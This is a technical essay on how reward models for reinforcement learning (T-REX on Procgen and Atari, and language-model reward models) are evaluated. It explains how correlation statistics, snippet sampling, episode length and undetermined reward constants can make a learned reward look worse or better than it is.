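Anyone with grouped data has to choose between computing one correlation over all the data and averaging the correlations within each group. Deutsch and colleagues describe both choices for translation, where a group is either the translations of one sentence or the output of one system. If all scores in a group are equal, its correlation is undefined, and the software usually leaves the group out of the average. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few wide bins, its average correlation rose by a large margin, mainly because difficult groups had dropped out. In a game,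 a level on which every agent earns the same score would also be left out. Anyone reporting an average correlation should therefore also give the number of groups it covers.

### Testing on a narrow range of returns

Experimenters sometimes test a reward model only on trajectories of similar quality, such as those from agents near the end of training. This weakens the correlation even if the model is equally good everywhere, because the same errors are larger relative to the differences in quality. Psychologists see the same problem with entrance exams, because a university can compare exam results with later grades only for the applicants it admitted.

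Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give a formula by Thorndike for estimating the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. Solved the other way, it predicts how far a correlation shrinks. If $\rho$ is the correlation over the full range and $u$ is the standard deviation of the true returns in the narrow sample divided by that in the full one, then

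$$r = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + u^2\rho^2}}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and one fifth of the original spread,

$$r = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{1 - 0.64 + 0.04 \times 0.64}} \approx 0.26$$

The strong correlation has become weak, but it is still positive. Since $u$ is positive, $r$ always has the same sign as $\rho$. Range restriction can therefore explain a weak correlation but not a negative one, unless the sample is also so small that random variation could make the correlation negative.

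This result assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter along its length. Suppose instead that the learned return rises with the true return among weak agents and falls among strong ones. A test on strong agents would then correctly give a negative correlation. It would reveal a real error in the model that a test over the full range had concealed.

Selecting trajectories by some third quantity $z$ is more dangerous. Pfaffel and colleagues give Thorndike's formula for this case as well. If $u$ now describes how much the selection narrows the spread of $z$, the correlation that remains between the true return $x$ and the learned return $y$ is

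$$r_{xy} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - (1 - u^2)\rho_{xz}\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{\big(1 - (1 - u^2)\rho_{xz}^2\big)\big(1 - (1 - u^2)\rho_{yz}^2\big)}}$$

The correlation can change sign because the numerator contains a subtraction. Let $z$ be how long the agent had trained when it produced the trajectory. In a constructed example, each return has a correlation of 0.8 with training time, and the two returns have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If the experimenter keeps only agents with similar training times, so that $u = 0.2$, the numerator is $0.5 - 0.96 \times 0.64 \approx -0.11$ and the correlation is about −0.30. The learned return had tracked the true return only because both rose during training. This is Simpson's paradox again, with a continuous scale in place of two groups. Episode length can have the same effect as training time (see the section on undetermined constants).

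### How much a correlation varies by chance

Ma and colleagues, who ran the translation workshop's 2019 comparison of metrics, noticed that correlations often fell when they kept only the best translation systems. With only four systems left, the correlations approached zero or became negative for seven of 18 language pairs. The metrics appeared to fail on good translations, which would have been a serious problem.

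Mathur and colleagues had a simpler explanation, that four systems of similar quality are too few for a correlation to mean much. They sorted the systems by human rating and calculated the correlation for each group of four adjacent systems, starting with the worst. For German–English, the metrics BLEU and chrF each had a correlation of 1 with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 on the top four. Those two groups share three systems, so a change in the metrics' reliability can hardly explain the reversal. With larger groups, the correlations were steadier and showed no consistent decline towards the top.

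A formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher shows how quickly this improves with more data. He transformed a correlation $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

For $n$ independent trajectories, $z$ is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Suppose the population correlation is 0.3 and the test set has ten trajectories. The population value of $z$ is then 0.31 and the standard error is 0.38, so 95% of estimates have a $z$ between −0.43 and 1.05, which corresponds to an $r$ between about −0.41 and 0.78. About one estimate in five is negative, even though the population correlation is positive.

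Training many models also makes an unlucky result more likely. Out of 45 such estimates, each from its own ten trajectories, about nine would be negative, and there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one would be below −0.5. Makiievskyi and colleagues trained 45 models per game and sometimes got highly negative correlations, which would fit this kind of noise if they had used very few test trajectories for each model.

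However, they had set aside 500 test demonstrations per game. With all 500, the standard error is about 0.045, and a correlation of −0.5 would be 12 standard errors below zero, which chance in the choice of test trajectories could not produce. The draft does not state how many demonstrations went into each correlation, so chance remains a possible explanation for their results. Anyone else can rule it out in minutes by using a bigger test set.

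Fisher's standard error is too small if a few trajectories dominate the correlation. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* points out that the usual confidence intervals for Pearson's coefficient assume that the two quantities have a joint normal distribution. Returns in games are often not normally distributed. A safer method is to resample the test trajectories many times with replacement, recalculate the correlation for each sample and look at the spread. If the sign depends on whether one trajectory is in the sample, the problem is an outlier.

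Accuracy also has sampling error, which is easy to miss when there are many pairs, as in T-REX's training data, because one odd episode affects every pair that includes it. Small sets of separate pairs can also have large sampling error. In a user study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues, an expert compared 148 pairs of simulated spacecraft landings, and participants then tuned reward functions against 15 of those pairs. If a reward function ranks 70% of all pairs correctly, its accuracy on 15 independent pairs has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The standard error of tau is twice as large, about 0.24.

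Some of the noise in accuracy comes from close pairs, where a tiny change turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Thompson and colleagues replace the right-or-wrong count with partial credit. For each pair of translation systems, they calculate the statistical confidence that one system is better, first from the human ratings and then from the metric's scores, and give more credit the closer the two confidences are. With this method they found statistically significant differences between 31% more pairs of metrics than with plain accuracy. The method could also work for reward models if the items compared are policies with many episodes each, because the confidence calculation needs repeated measurements.

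### Separating test noise from differences between models

Correlations may vary across training runs because of the test noise just described, or because the models really differ, since each learned from its own sample of demonstrations and started from its own random weights. The smallest Procgen runs used nine demonstrations, so two models might have learned from almost entirely different episodes. Learned rewards can fail when someone trains a new policy on them from scratch, and McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that the severity of these failures can depend on the reward model's design and on which trajectories are in its training data.

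A larger test set makes it possible to tell models apart because it reduces test noise without changing the differences between them. In a constructed example, five models trained with different seeds have correlations of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.6, with a variance of 0.24. When the population correlation is near zero, test noise has a variance of about $1/(n-1)$. If each model were scored on a separate set of ten trajectories, noise would contribute about 0.11, or nearly half of the variance. With 500 trajectories each, noise would contribute 0.002, and almost all of the variance would come from differences between the models.

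Splitting the test set in half shows, without a formula, whether it is large enough to rank the models. The experimenter scores every model on each half. If the model with a correlation of −0.6 on the first half is also near −0.6 on the second, it has learned something that correlates negatively with the true return. If the models rank in a different order on the second half, the test set is too small to rank them.

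The two cases need different fixes. Differences between models may shrink with more demonstrations or by averaging several reward models. They also make single runs unreliable, because the seed with a correlation of 0.6 is as much an accident of its training data as the one with −0.6. The Procgen runs are well suited to telling the two cases apart because they include several seeds at each training-set size. If the negative correlations occurred mostly in the runs with small training sets, an unlucky sample of demonstrations would be a plausible cause, but if they persisted at a training-set size of 1,000, the snippets and their labels would more likely be at fault.

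## Snippet labels and sampling that reward the passage of time

T-REX labels pairs of snippets by the ranking of the trajectories they came from, so a low-reward stretch of a good trajectory counts as better than a high-reward stretch of a bad one. These labeling errors limit the accuracy that any reward function can reach, including the true one.

In a constructed example, trajectory A earns 6 points and trajectory B earns 4. Each consists of ten snippets, none with more than one point, and the experimenter picks one snippet at random from each. A's snippet has a point and B's doesn't in $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of cases. The reverse happens in $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$, and the remaining 48% are ties. The label always favours A, so if a tie counts as half correct, the true reward scores

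$$0.36 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.48 = 60\%$$

The true reward does much worse if A earns all six points in a single snippet. A's snippet then has more points in only 10% of cases and B's has more in $0.9 \times 0.4 = 36\%$, so the true reward's accuracy falls to $0.10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.54 = 37\%$. A model can reach 73% on the same labels by learning to score the six-point snippet highest and the one-point snippets below the empty ones.

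With more trajectories, such errors partly cancel out, unless they are systematic. The way T-REX chooses its snippets can make them so.

### Where the snippets start

For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues took a snippet from the worse trajectory, then a snippet of equal length, starting at the same step or later, from the better one. This worked better than choosing both snippets at random. They suggested that the rule helps because it avoids comparing a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one, and because it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. They instead paired snippets at random for their simulated robots and used full trajectories for Enduro.

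The developers of DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, kept the rule in their version of T-REX. Their documentation page, DI-engine's *TREX*, justifies it on the grounds that later states are usually better than early ones. The source code, *ding.reward_model.trex_reward_model*, labels it a "progress prior" and shows the details. Let the worse trajectory last $T_i$ steps, the better one $T_j$, and the snippets $L$. The program draws the two starting steps uniformly from these ranges:

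$$t_i \in \{0, \dots, \min(T_i, T_j) - L\}, \qquad t_j \in \{t_i, \dots, T_j - L\}$$

Now consider a time-only model, whose score for a step rises with the step number and depends on nothing else. It scores the later of two snippets higher, and under this rule the later snippet always comes from the better trajectory. The model can fail only when both snippets start at the same step. For two trajectories of 1,000 steps and snippets of 50, each trajectory has 951 possible starting steps, and the chance of a tie is

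$$\frac{1}{951}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{951}\right) \approx 0.8\%$$

The time-only model therefore has an accuracy of about 99.6% without using any information about the game. The DI-engine code computes accuracy on the same pairs it used for training, so this accuracy can't reveal the problem. But the code also logs each demonstration's learned return next to its true return, so an experimenter can compute the correlation between them.

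The rule also keeps the worst consequence of rewarding time out of the comparisons. Suppose one Coinrun agent gets the coin at step 200 and another wanders until the level times out at step 1,000. Because the range for $t_i$ depends on the shorter trajectory, the program takes the failed agent's snippet from its first 200 steps. Its last 800 steps are never compared with this success, so the model can't learn from this pair that they are worthless.

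### Random sampling can reveal time too

Dropping the rule doesn't always solve the problem, because longer trajectories supply later snippets. Suppose an agent that dies lasts 100 steps and one that succeeds lasts 200. If the experimenter picks 50-step snippets at random, the snippet from the failed run starts between steps 0 and 50, and the snippet from the successful run starts between steps 0 and 150. A model that rewards only the passage of time then orders about 83% of the pairs correctly. If the failed run instead timed out at 1,000 steps, the same model would order only 8% of the pairs correctly.

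If nine out of ten failures are deaths and the rest are time-outs, its accuracy on pairs of one success and one failure is

$$0.9 \times 0.83 + 0.1 \times 0.08 \approx 76\%$$

Most experimenters would call that decent. The rare time-outs barely lower the snippet accuracy, but they can dominate the correlation over whole trajectories.

### The U-shaped curves

Makiievskyi and colleagues found signs of such a model when they plotted the learned reward over sample demonstrations. The curves were "U"-shaped, with negative reward for the first steps and gradually more for later ones. The researchers concluded that the models had learned almost nothing about the games, and that a simple preference for later steps could explain the models' performance. They don't mention in their draft whether their version of T-REX kept the rule about starting steps.

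A reward that only rises is not U-shaped, but its running total can be. Take a constructed model that gives a reward of $t - 150$ at step $t$. Its total over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$\hat R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (t - 150) = \frac{T(T - 299)}{2}$$

This total falls to −11,175 by step 150, then rises and passes zero at step 299. The team plotted cumulative rewards for Fruitbot, so the U-shaped curves may also have been cumulative.

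The three Coinrun episodes from above then have these learned returns:

| Episode | Steps | Coin | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 200 | Yes | −9,900 |
| Death | 100 | No | −9,950 |
| Time-out | 1,000 | No | 350,500 |

Failing slowly scores highest under this reward by a huge margin, so an agent trained on it would benefit from avoiding both the enemies and the coin.

If half of the test demonstrations are successes, 45% are deaths and 5% are time-outs, Pearson's coefficient is −0.23. The same model has the 76% snippet accuracy calculated above, so a preference for later steps is enough to produce the mismatch. Its accuracy on whole trajectories with different true returns is 90%, because a success still scores slightly higher than a death. Pearson's coefficient is negative only because of the time-outs, so this is also an example of the outlier problem in the previous section.

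### Why the sign changes from game to game

With a reward of $t - 150$, extra steps lower the learned return before step 150 and raise it afterwards. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on how long episodes last and on whether better agents last longer:

| | Episodes end before step 150 | Episodes end after step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Better agents last longer | Negative | Positive |
| Better agents finish sooner | Positive | Negative |

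In a survival game, for example, a weak agent might die at step 40 and a strong one at step 120. Their learned returns are −5,180 and −10,740, so the strong agent ranks lower. If they die at steps 400 and 1,000 instead, the returns are 20,200 and 350,500, and the strong agent correctly ranks higher. Snippet accuracy does not predict which of these will happen.

The number 150 is also arbitrary, because comparisons between snippets of equal length don't determine it (see the next section). Two models trained on the same game could rank every snippet pair the same way and still have correlations of opposite sign. This would explain some of the erratic results in the Procgen runs, and could also explain why the very negative correlations disappeared when the team took absolute values.

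### How a model could tell the time

A T-REX model receives only a few frames at once and no step counter, so it has to infer elapsed time from the frames. Makiievskyi and colleagues suspected that it used the backgrounds, because Procgen has a fixed number of them. They considered removing the backgrounds but report no result. Their explanation is incomplete, because a background can help the model tell the beginning of a level from its end only if it changes or scrolls as the agent moves.

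The games contain more obvious clues to how much time has passed. In Bigfish the player's fish grows as it eats, and in Coinrun the coin is at the end of the level, so a view of the last stretch usually comes late in the episode. These clues are harder to remove because they also show progress. A model that relies on them will reward an agent for getting further. This is often reasonable, but it fails when an agent can stay in an advanced position and collect the same high reward at every step.

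In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues covered the score and the number of lives in every game, partly so that the network couldn't simply read the score. In some games they also covered other displays, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest. But they couldn't cover the signs of progress in the game itself, such as the missing bricks in Breakout.

### Did T-REX learn more than survival on Atari?

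The U-shaped curves contributed to the Procgen team's suspicion that T-REX had learned little more than survival on Atari. Three of the four T-REX authors had already tested a similar suspicion about a later method, D-REX, which they introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). D-REX needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, makes it progressively worse by adding more random actions, and ranks the resulting trajectories by how much randomness they contain. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking. A sigmoid makes every reward positive before the final training, so a bonus for staying alive might have explained the good scores.

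In an appendix, the D-REX paper therefore tests agents trained on a reward of 1 for every step. These agents reached moderate to good scores in several games, so the suspicion was reasonable. But they did not learn to play Enduro or Seaquest, both of which D-REX learned, and they beat D-REX only in Pong.

Seaquest is the best evidence for T-REX on Atari. T-REX trained there on snippets chosen by the rule, and its policy scored 747 points, compared with 600 for the best demonstration. A reward for survival alone would probably not have achieved that. Enduro is weaker evidence because T-REX did not use short snippets there. Pong supports the Procgen team's doubt because the T-REX model gave long games higher rewards.

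A constant reward is also a rather easy baseline to beat. A model that rewards visible progress gives an agent a reason to advance quickly, which a constant can't do. To see whether their models had learned to reward progress, Brown and colleagues examined the frames with the highest and lowest learned rewards in the T-REX experiments. In Breakout, the lowest-scoring frame had all its bricks, and the highest-scoring one had lost many of them. In Space Invaders, the lowest came from the start of a game, and the highest had no aliens left, although no demonstration had got that far. The highest in Q\*bert came from the second level. All of these frames fit a model that rewards progress.

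Other games fit this pattern less well. In Beam Rider, the highest-scoring frame showed the destruction of an enemy ship, and the lowest showed the player losing a life. In Enduro, the highest-scoring frame showed the car overtaking, and the lowest showed it falling behind. These models seem to have learned about events as well as time, though two extreme frames per game are weak evidence of how a model behaves on other frames.

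The robot experiments give clearer evidence because elapsed time could not help a model rank the snippets. Every demonstration lasted 1,000 steps and Brown and colleagues paired the snippets at random, so a model that used only time would have ranked 50% of the pairs correctly. T-REX still learned a useful reward. With the weakest set of HalfCheetah demonstrations, its policy travelled 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration.

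Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, also started T-REX snippets at random steps. They then trained policies only on recorded data, using twelve datasets from simulated robots and one from a 3D game. Averaged over all 13, the policies scored 81 with the learned reward, 79 with the true reward and 36 with a constant reward. These averages use the best result from several sizes of ranked set for each dataset, which raises T-REX's score, but hardly by enough to explain its 45-point lead over the constant reward. In the 3D game alone, the learned reward scored 34.5, the constant reward 33.1 and plain copying of the data 33.8, so that game is a weak test of any reward.

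The team's doubt therefore seems too strong for T-REX in general. It is reasonable for Pong. It may well also be right about the team's own models, because Procgen episodes vary in length and the team may have kept the rule.

### Rewards that measure progress on purpose

Some robotics researchers want a reward that rises over time. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on videos of robots and people to estimate how far apart in time two frames are. The estimate then serves as a reward at each step for moving towards the end of the task. This depends on videos that show progress as time passes. A Coinrun episode that times out would be a bad example to learn from, because hundreds of steps pass without progress.

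*PROGRESSOR* (2025) presents a similar method that partly addresses this problem. While the robot trains, the method lowers its progress predictions for unfamiliar observations, which are common when the robot isn't yet an expert. T-REX has no such correction once its reward model is frozen.

### Testing for a time-only model

The quickest way to test whether a reward model relies on time is to measure its accuracy, without retraining, on three sets of snippet pairs from the same trajectories. The better trajectory's snippet starts later than the other snippet in the first set, at the same step in the second, and earlier in the third. A model that rewards only the passage of time scores 100%, 50% and 0% on these sets. If a real model scores 90% on the first set and 55% on the second, most of its accuracy above chance came from time.

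It also helps to score the time-only model, whose reward is the step number, on the pairs the experimenter already has. An accuracy of 76% is much less impressive if the step number alone also reaches 76%. The same baseline shows what correlation to expect from the totals, although this will change with the constant. For the policy, the equivalent baseline is a reward of 1 per step, as in the D-REX experiments.

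A further check can show whether the model has learned anything besides time. For each step $t$, the experimenter averages the learned reward over all test trajectories that are still running, and subtracts this average $\bar r_t$ before adding up the rewards:

$$\hat R_{\text{adj}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big(\hat r(o_t, a_t) - \bar r_t\big)$$

If a model's reward depends only on the time step, every adjusted return is zero. If the adjustment turns a negative correlation clearly positive, the model had learned something useful that its higher rewards for later steps were masking. The adjustment works poorly at late steps that only a few trajectories reach. In the Coinrun example, only trajectories that time out last beyond step 200, so subtracting their own average removes any sign that the model rewards or penalizes stalling.

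### Removing the time signal from training

The simplest fix is to start both training snippets at the same step, so that time can't distinguish them. However, the late steps of a long failure have no counterpart in a shorter success, so such pairs provide no labels for them. Snippets that start at different steps can cover those late steps, provided that the better trajectory's snippet comes later in half of the pairs and earlier in the other half. The time-only model then still scores 50%, and the end of a time-out sometimes appears as the worse snippet.

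Both repairs lose the advantage that Brown and colleagues found when they introduced their rule. They also leave the dull-snippet errors in place, so accuracy will probably fall even as the reward improves. An experimenter who compares sampling methods by snippet accuracy, with each method measured on its own pairs, will tend to choose the wrong one.

Labelling snippets by their own true rewards, which improved the Procgen team's models, addresses both the errors and the time signal. Much of the correction comes from ties. Most pairs of Coinrun snippets contain no coin, so they are labelled 0.5, which trains the model to give both snippets the same summed reward. Under the $t - 150$ model, the sums for two empty 50-step snippets that start 100 steps apart differ by $50 \times 100 = 5{,}000$. The resulting loss is so large that training would quickly flatten the slope. This correction is lost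 if the experimenter discards ties.

On a task with a known reward, true snippet labels also help to tell two explanations apart. If the upward slope disappears with true labels and returns with inherited ones, the labels and sampling caused it. If the slope disappears but the totals still have the wrong sign, the next possible cause to check is the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

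## Episode length and the constants that comparisons leave open

Comparisons between snippets of equal length cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step, and the arbitrary 150 in the time-only model is one example. Suppose a learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant $c$ at every step. Both 50-step snippets in a pair then score $50c$ too high, so the difference between their sums stays the same. The Bradley–Terry probability, the loss and the snippet accuracy depend only on that difference, so they are the same for every value of $c$.

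Over whole trajectories the constant no longer cancels, because a trajectory of $T$ steps gains $cT$ and trajectories differ in length. If the model also multiplies the true reward by a positive number $a$, which only changes the units, the learned return is

$$\hat R = aR + cT$$

Its covariance with the true return, which has the same sign as Pearson's coefficient, is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat R, R) = a \operatorname{Var}(R) + c \operatorname{Cov}(T, R)$$

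The first term is positive whenever the true returns vary. The second is negative if $c$ is negative and better trajectories last longer, or if $c$ is positive and better trajectories finish sooner. When better trajectories last longer, the correlation is negative if

$$c < -\frac{a \operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Cov}(T, R)}$$

When they finish sooner, the right-hand side is positive and the correlation is negative if $c$ lies above it.

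Here is a constructed example in which the learned reward is 0.3 too low at every step and correct in every other way:

| Trajectory | Steps | True reward per step | True return | Learned reward per step | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | −0.20 | −20 |
| B | 200 | 0.12 | 24 | −0.18 | −36 |
| C | 300 | 0.14 | 42 | −0.16 | −48 |
| D | 400 | 0.16 | 64 | −0.14 | −56 |

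The model scores fifty-step snippets from trajectories A, B, C and D at −10, −9, −8 and −7, so it ranks every pair of snippets from different trajectories correctly. But it puts every pair of whole trajectories in the wrong order, and its Pearson correlation with the true reward over whole trajectories is −0.97.

In this example the correlation falls sharply from 0.91 at $c = -0.15$ to −0.68 at $c = -0.20$, changing sign at $c = -0.18$. If $c$ is very large in either direction, the learned return depends almost entirely on episode length. Length and true return have a correlation of 0.995 here, so the correlation between learned and true return approaches 0.995 for large positive $c$ and −0.995 for large negative $c$.

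Taking the absolute value of each learned reward in the table gives returns of 20, 36, 48 and 56 and changes the correlation from −0.97 to 0.97, much as it did for Makiievskyi and colleagues. A negative constant is probably not the only fault in their models, though, because true snippet labels improved them even though these labels constrain the constant no more than inherited labels do.

The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length. *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a tutorial for the open-source library imitation, includes a log from a pendulum task with an average true return of about −1,320 and an average learned return of about 71. The reward model's accuracy on its 20 training comparisons was 90%. The averages have opposite signs, but every episode lasts 200 steps, so a constant would add the same amount to each episode's learned return and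 could not affect how the episodes rank.

### What sets the constant in practice

When the labels don't determine $c$, the network's random initialisation often does. The last layer usually has a bias, a single number that it adds to every output. Each labelled pair pushes the rewards of its two snippets in opposite directions by equal amounts, so the effects on the bias cancel and it stays at its initial value. Other weights can still shift the average output while the network learns to tell steps apart, but the loss doesn't correct such a shift.

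A penalty on the size of the outputs determines the constant. Ibarz and colleagues added to their loss a term proportional to the square of the predicted reward. Among rewards that differ only by a constant, this term is smallest for the one whose average over the training data is zero, because $\sum (\hat r + c)^2$ is smallest when $c$ is minus the average of $\hat r$. Other researchers have passed the output through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1 and so limits the constant without determining it.

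Ibarz and colleagues also normalised the reward directly, rescaling it every 100,000 agent steps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled snippets. They chose the standard deviation by experiment because their learning algorithm was very sensitive to the scale of the reward. A normalised reward of zero means that a step is as good as the average labelled step, whose true reward need not be zero.

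The constant then depends on which snippets are in the labelled data. If the labelled data in the example above contain equal numbers of snippets from A to D, the average true reward is 0.13 per step, so normalisation sets $c$ to −0.13 and the coefficient is 0.97. If the agent improves and new snippets raise the average to 0.20, $c$ becomes −0.20 and the coefficient on the same four trajectories falls to −0.68, although only the constant has changed.

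The scatter plots in the same study could not have revealed a wrong constant, because all the stretches of play within each plot were the same length, so a constant would have moved every point by the same amount. The plots suited the study's experiments, in which the agent never saw an episode end. An experimenter whose episodes vary in length needs to plot totals over whole episodes.

### Agents that can end an episode or prolong it

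A wrong constant can also ruin a policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions predict the same preferences between snippets of equal length. The problem can occur in any task where episodes from the same state can end after different numbers of steps, which includes most tasks that end in success or failure.

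Another form of this problem appears in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. Let $D$ be the probability the classifier assigns to a step being the expert's. One common reward, $-\log(1 - D)$, is always positive, while another, $\log D$, is always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that positive rewards encourage an agent to survive, negative rewards encourage it to end the episode, and either bias can prevent it from learning the task.

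The remedy in that work is a reward that can take either sign. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the formula $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which is positive when the classifier rates the expert as more likely than the agent and negative when it rates the expert as less likely. The paper also warns that if an agent can end a task by dying as well as by succeeding, penalties that are too heavy may lead it to end the episode as quickly as possible without finishing the task.

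An undecided classifier outputs $D = 0.5$, which gives a reward of 0, but preference learning from equal-length comparisons has no such neutral point. The sigmoid in T-REX favours long episodes, as $-\log(1 - D)$ does, which would hurt performance in tasks where the agent should finish quickly.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of small tasks that, like unit tests in software, each test for one fault. Two of them test for this fault. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode ends at step 10, or end it early by moving to a third state. The agent gains 1 point per step in EarlyTerm+, so it should stay as long as possible, and loses 1 point per step in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave at once.

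Of three implementations of the imitation algorithm GAIL, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. Anyone who had tested only one implementation on one task could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the algorithm.

Freire and colleagues also ran the preference method of Christiano and colleagues with 15 random seeds. On the same task, some runs performed like the expert and others no better than chance. Every step in these tasks has the same true reward, so all snippets of equal length tie, and any constant reward fits the labels perfectly. The network therefore kept its randomly initialised reward throughout training, and the agent's performance depended on whether that reward had the right sign.

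Knox and colleagues found a similar failure with human labels. Their participants compared three-step snippets from a delivery task on a grid, where each move usually loses 1 or 2 points, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Some pairs contained a snippet in which the episode ended before the third step. When the researchers left those pairs out, the standard model, which assumes people judge snippets by summed reward, led to a policy that scored −12.7 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. When they kept the pairs and split the full data into five or ten parts, the same model produced a near-optimal policy from every part.

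### A free constant for every prompt

A reward model for a language model usually scores a whole response at once, so there are no steps for a constant to accumulate over. But labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, and this leaves a different constant open. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that adding the same number to every score doesn't change a Bradley–Terry probability. If every comparison stays within one prompt, the number can differ from prompt to prompt. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) writes the equivalent rewards as

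$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ can be any function of the prompt.

Two prompts with two responses each are enough to show what can happen. The numbers are constructed:

| Prompt | True scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 9 | 1, 2 |
| Second | 2, 3 | 5, 6 |

The model picks the better response to each prompt, so its accuracy within prompts is 100%, but Pearson's coefficient over all four responses is −0.92. The differences within the prompts contribute 1 to its numerator, and the gap between the prompts contributes $6 \times (-4) = -24$. The easy and hard game levels in the section on measurement show the same pattern, but here the training method itself permits it.

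In real reward models, these constants are not arbitrary, since they can be partly predicted from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and averaged the scores that a reward model gave them. For one reward model, a linear model that used only the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variance in these averages on new prompts.

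The team offers two possible reasons. Reward models start as pretrained language models and are trained on many prompts with few responses each, so a single scale for all prompts may be the easiest thing to learn. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt. The team admits that both reasons are speculation. Predictable constants can also be wrong, since a model that wrongly scored every mathematics prompt low would still be predictable.

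*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared the constants with human ratings. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores, but about 0% of the variance in the human ratings. On an older dataset, HelpSteer, where the human ratings do vary between prompts, a model's average score for a prompt's responses had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with their average human rating. The constants are therefore too large in places, but on HelpSteer they vary in the right direction, unlike those in the table above.

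Pooling prompts can also make a model look better at ranking responses than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Some prompts had better responses than others, and both the scores and the labels reflected those differences, which raised the pooled correlation. A pooled correlation alone, whether high or low, is weak evidence of how well a model ranks responses to one prompt.

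### Repairs for episodes of different lengths

Dividing both returns by episode length is the quickest way to test whether the constant causes the negative correlation. The mean learned reward per step is the mean true reward times $a$, plus $c$, so the constant shifts every trajectory's mean by the same amount. In the example with trajectories A to D, the correlation between the means is 1. If the correlation of the means is stable across several seeds while the correlation of the sums changes sign, the constant is almost certainly the cause.

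Means are a poor replacement for returns in other respects, because they ignore how long an agent collects reward. An agent that earns 0.9 points per step for 1,000 steps has a return of 900, but a lower mean than an agent that earns 1 point per step for 100 steps and then dies. Using means also doesn't change the reward itself, so a policy trained on that reward will still maximise the sum, including $cT$.

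Keeping only trajectories of similar length also removes the effect of the constant. But selecting by a third quantity, here length, can weaken or reverse a correlation, as the section on measurement showed for training time. If good agents differ from bad ones mainly by surviving longer, the selection discards most of that difference.

If the true return of some trajectories is known, an experimenter can estimate the constant by regressing the true return on the learned return and the length. In the example this gives $R = \hat R + 0.3T$, so adding 0.3 to every learned reward corrects the model. With noisy data the estimate can be unreliable, because the learned return and the length may be strongly correlated (−0.99 in the example). The method also needs true returns, which are unavailable in the tasks that reward learning is meant for.

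Comparing snippets of different lengths gives information about the constant $c$ added to each step's reward. The difference between the two sums then contains $c(T_1 - T_2)$, where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the lengths, so the loss depends on $c$. Suppose the true reward is $-1$ per step plus a reward for reaching the goal, and one snippet reaches the goal in three steps and another in one. The goal reward cancels, so the true reward gives the shorter snippet a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$ of being preferred. If the labeler prefers the shorter snippet, the loss is 0.13. A model with the same goal reward but $+1$ per step gives that snippet a probability of 0.12, and the loss is 2.13.

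T-REX already has a ranking of whole trajectories, so it could add such pairs without any new labels. However, the model could then learn to rank trajectories by length. In the example, every better trajectory is also longer, and any constant above −0.14 ranks all four correctly. Raising the constant further keeps lowering the loss, so training could turn a model that undervalues long episodes into one that rewards only length. To prevent this, some pairs need to have a better trajectory that is shorter, but not every game provides them.

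Knox and colleagues treated an agent that has finished an episode as waiting in a final state, and fixed the reward of every waiting step at 0. This let them compare three-step snippets that contain different numbers of real steps. They took a snippet that ended an episode, dropped its first one or two steps, added the same number of waiting steps at the end, and compared the result with the original. Fixing the waiting reward at 0 affects the constant only if the training data contain snippets with waiting steps.

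Knox and colleagues call their method imperfect because it assumes that labellers value the time after an episode at zero, which may not be true. Someone who knows that a robot can start another useful job when it finishes this one may prefer an early finish for that reason. The experimenter also adds this zero as knowledge about the task, and no one can confirm it from the preferences alone.

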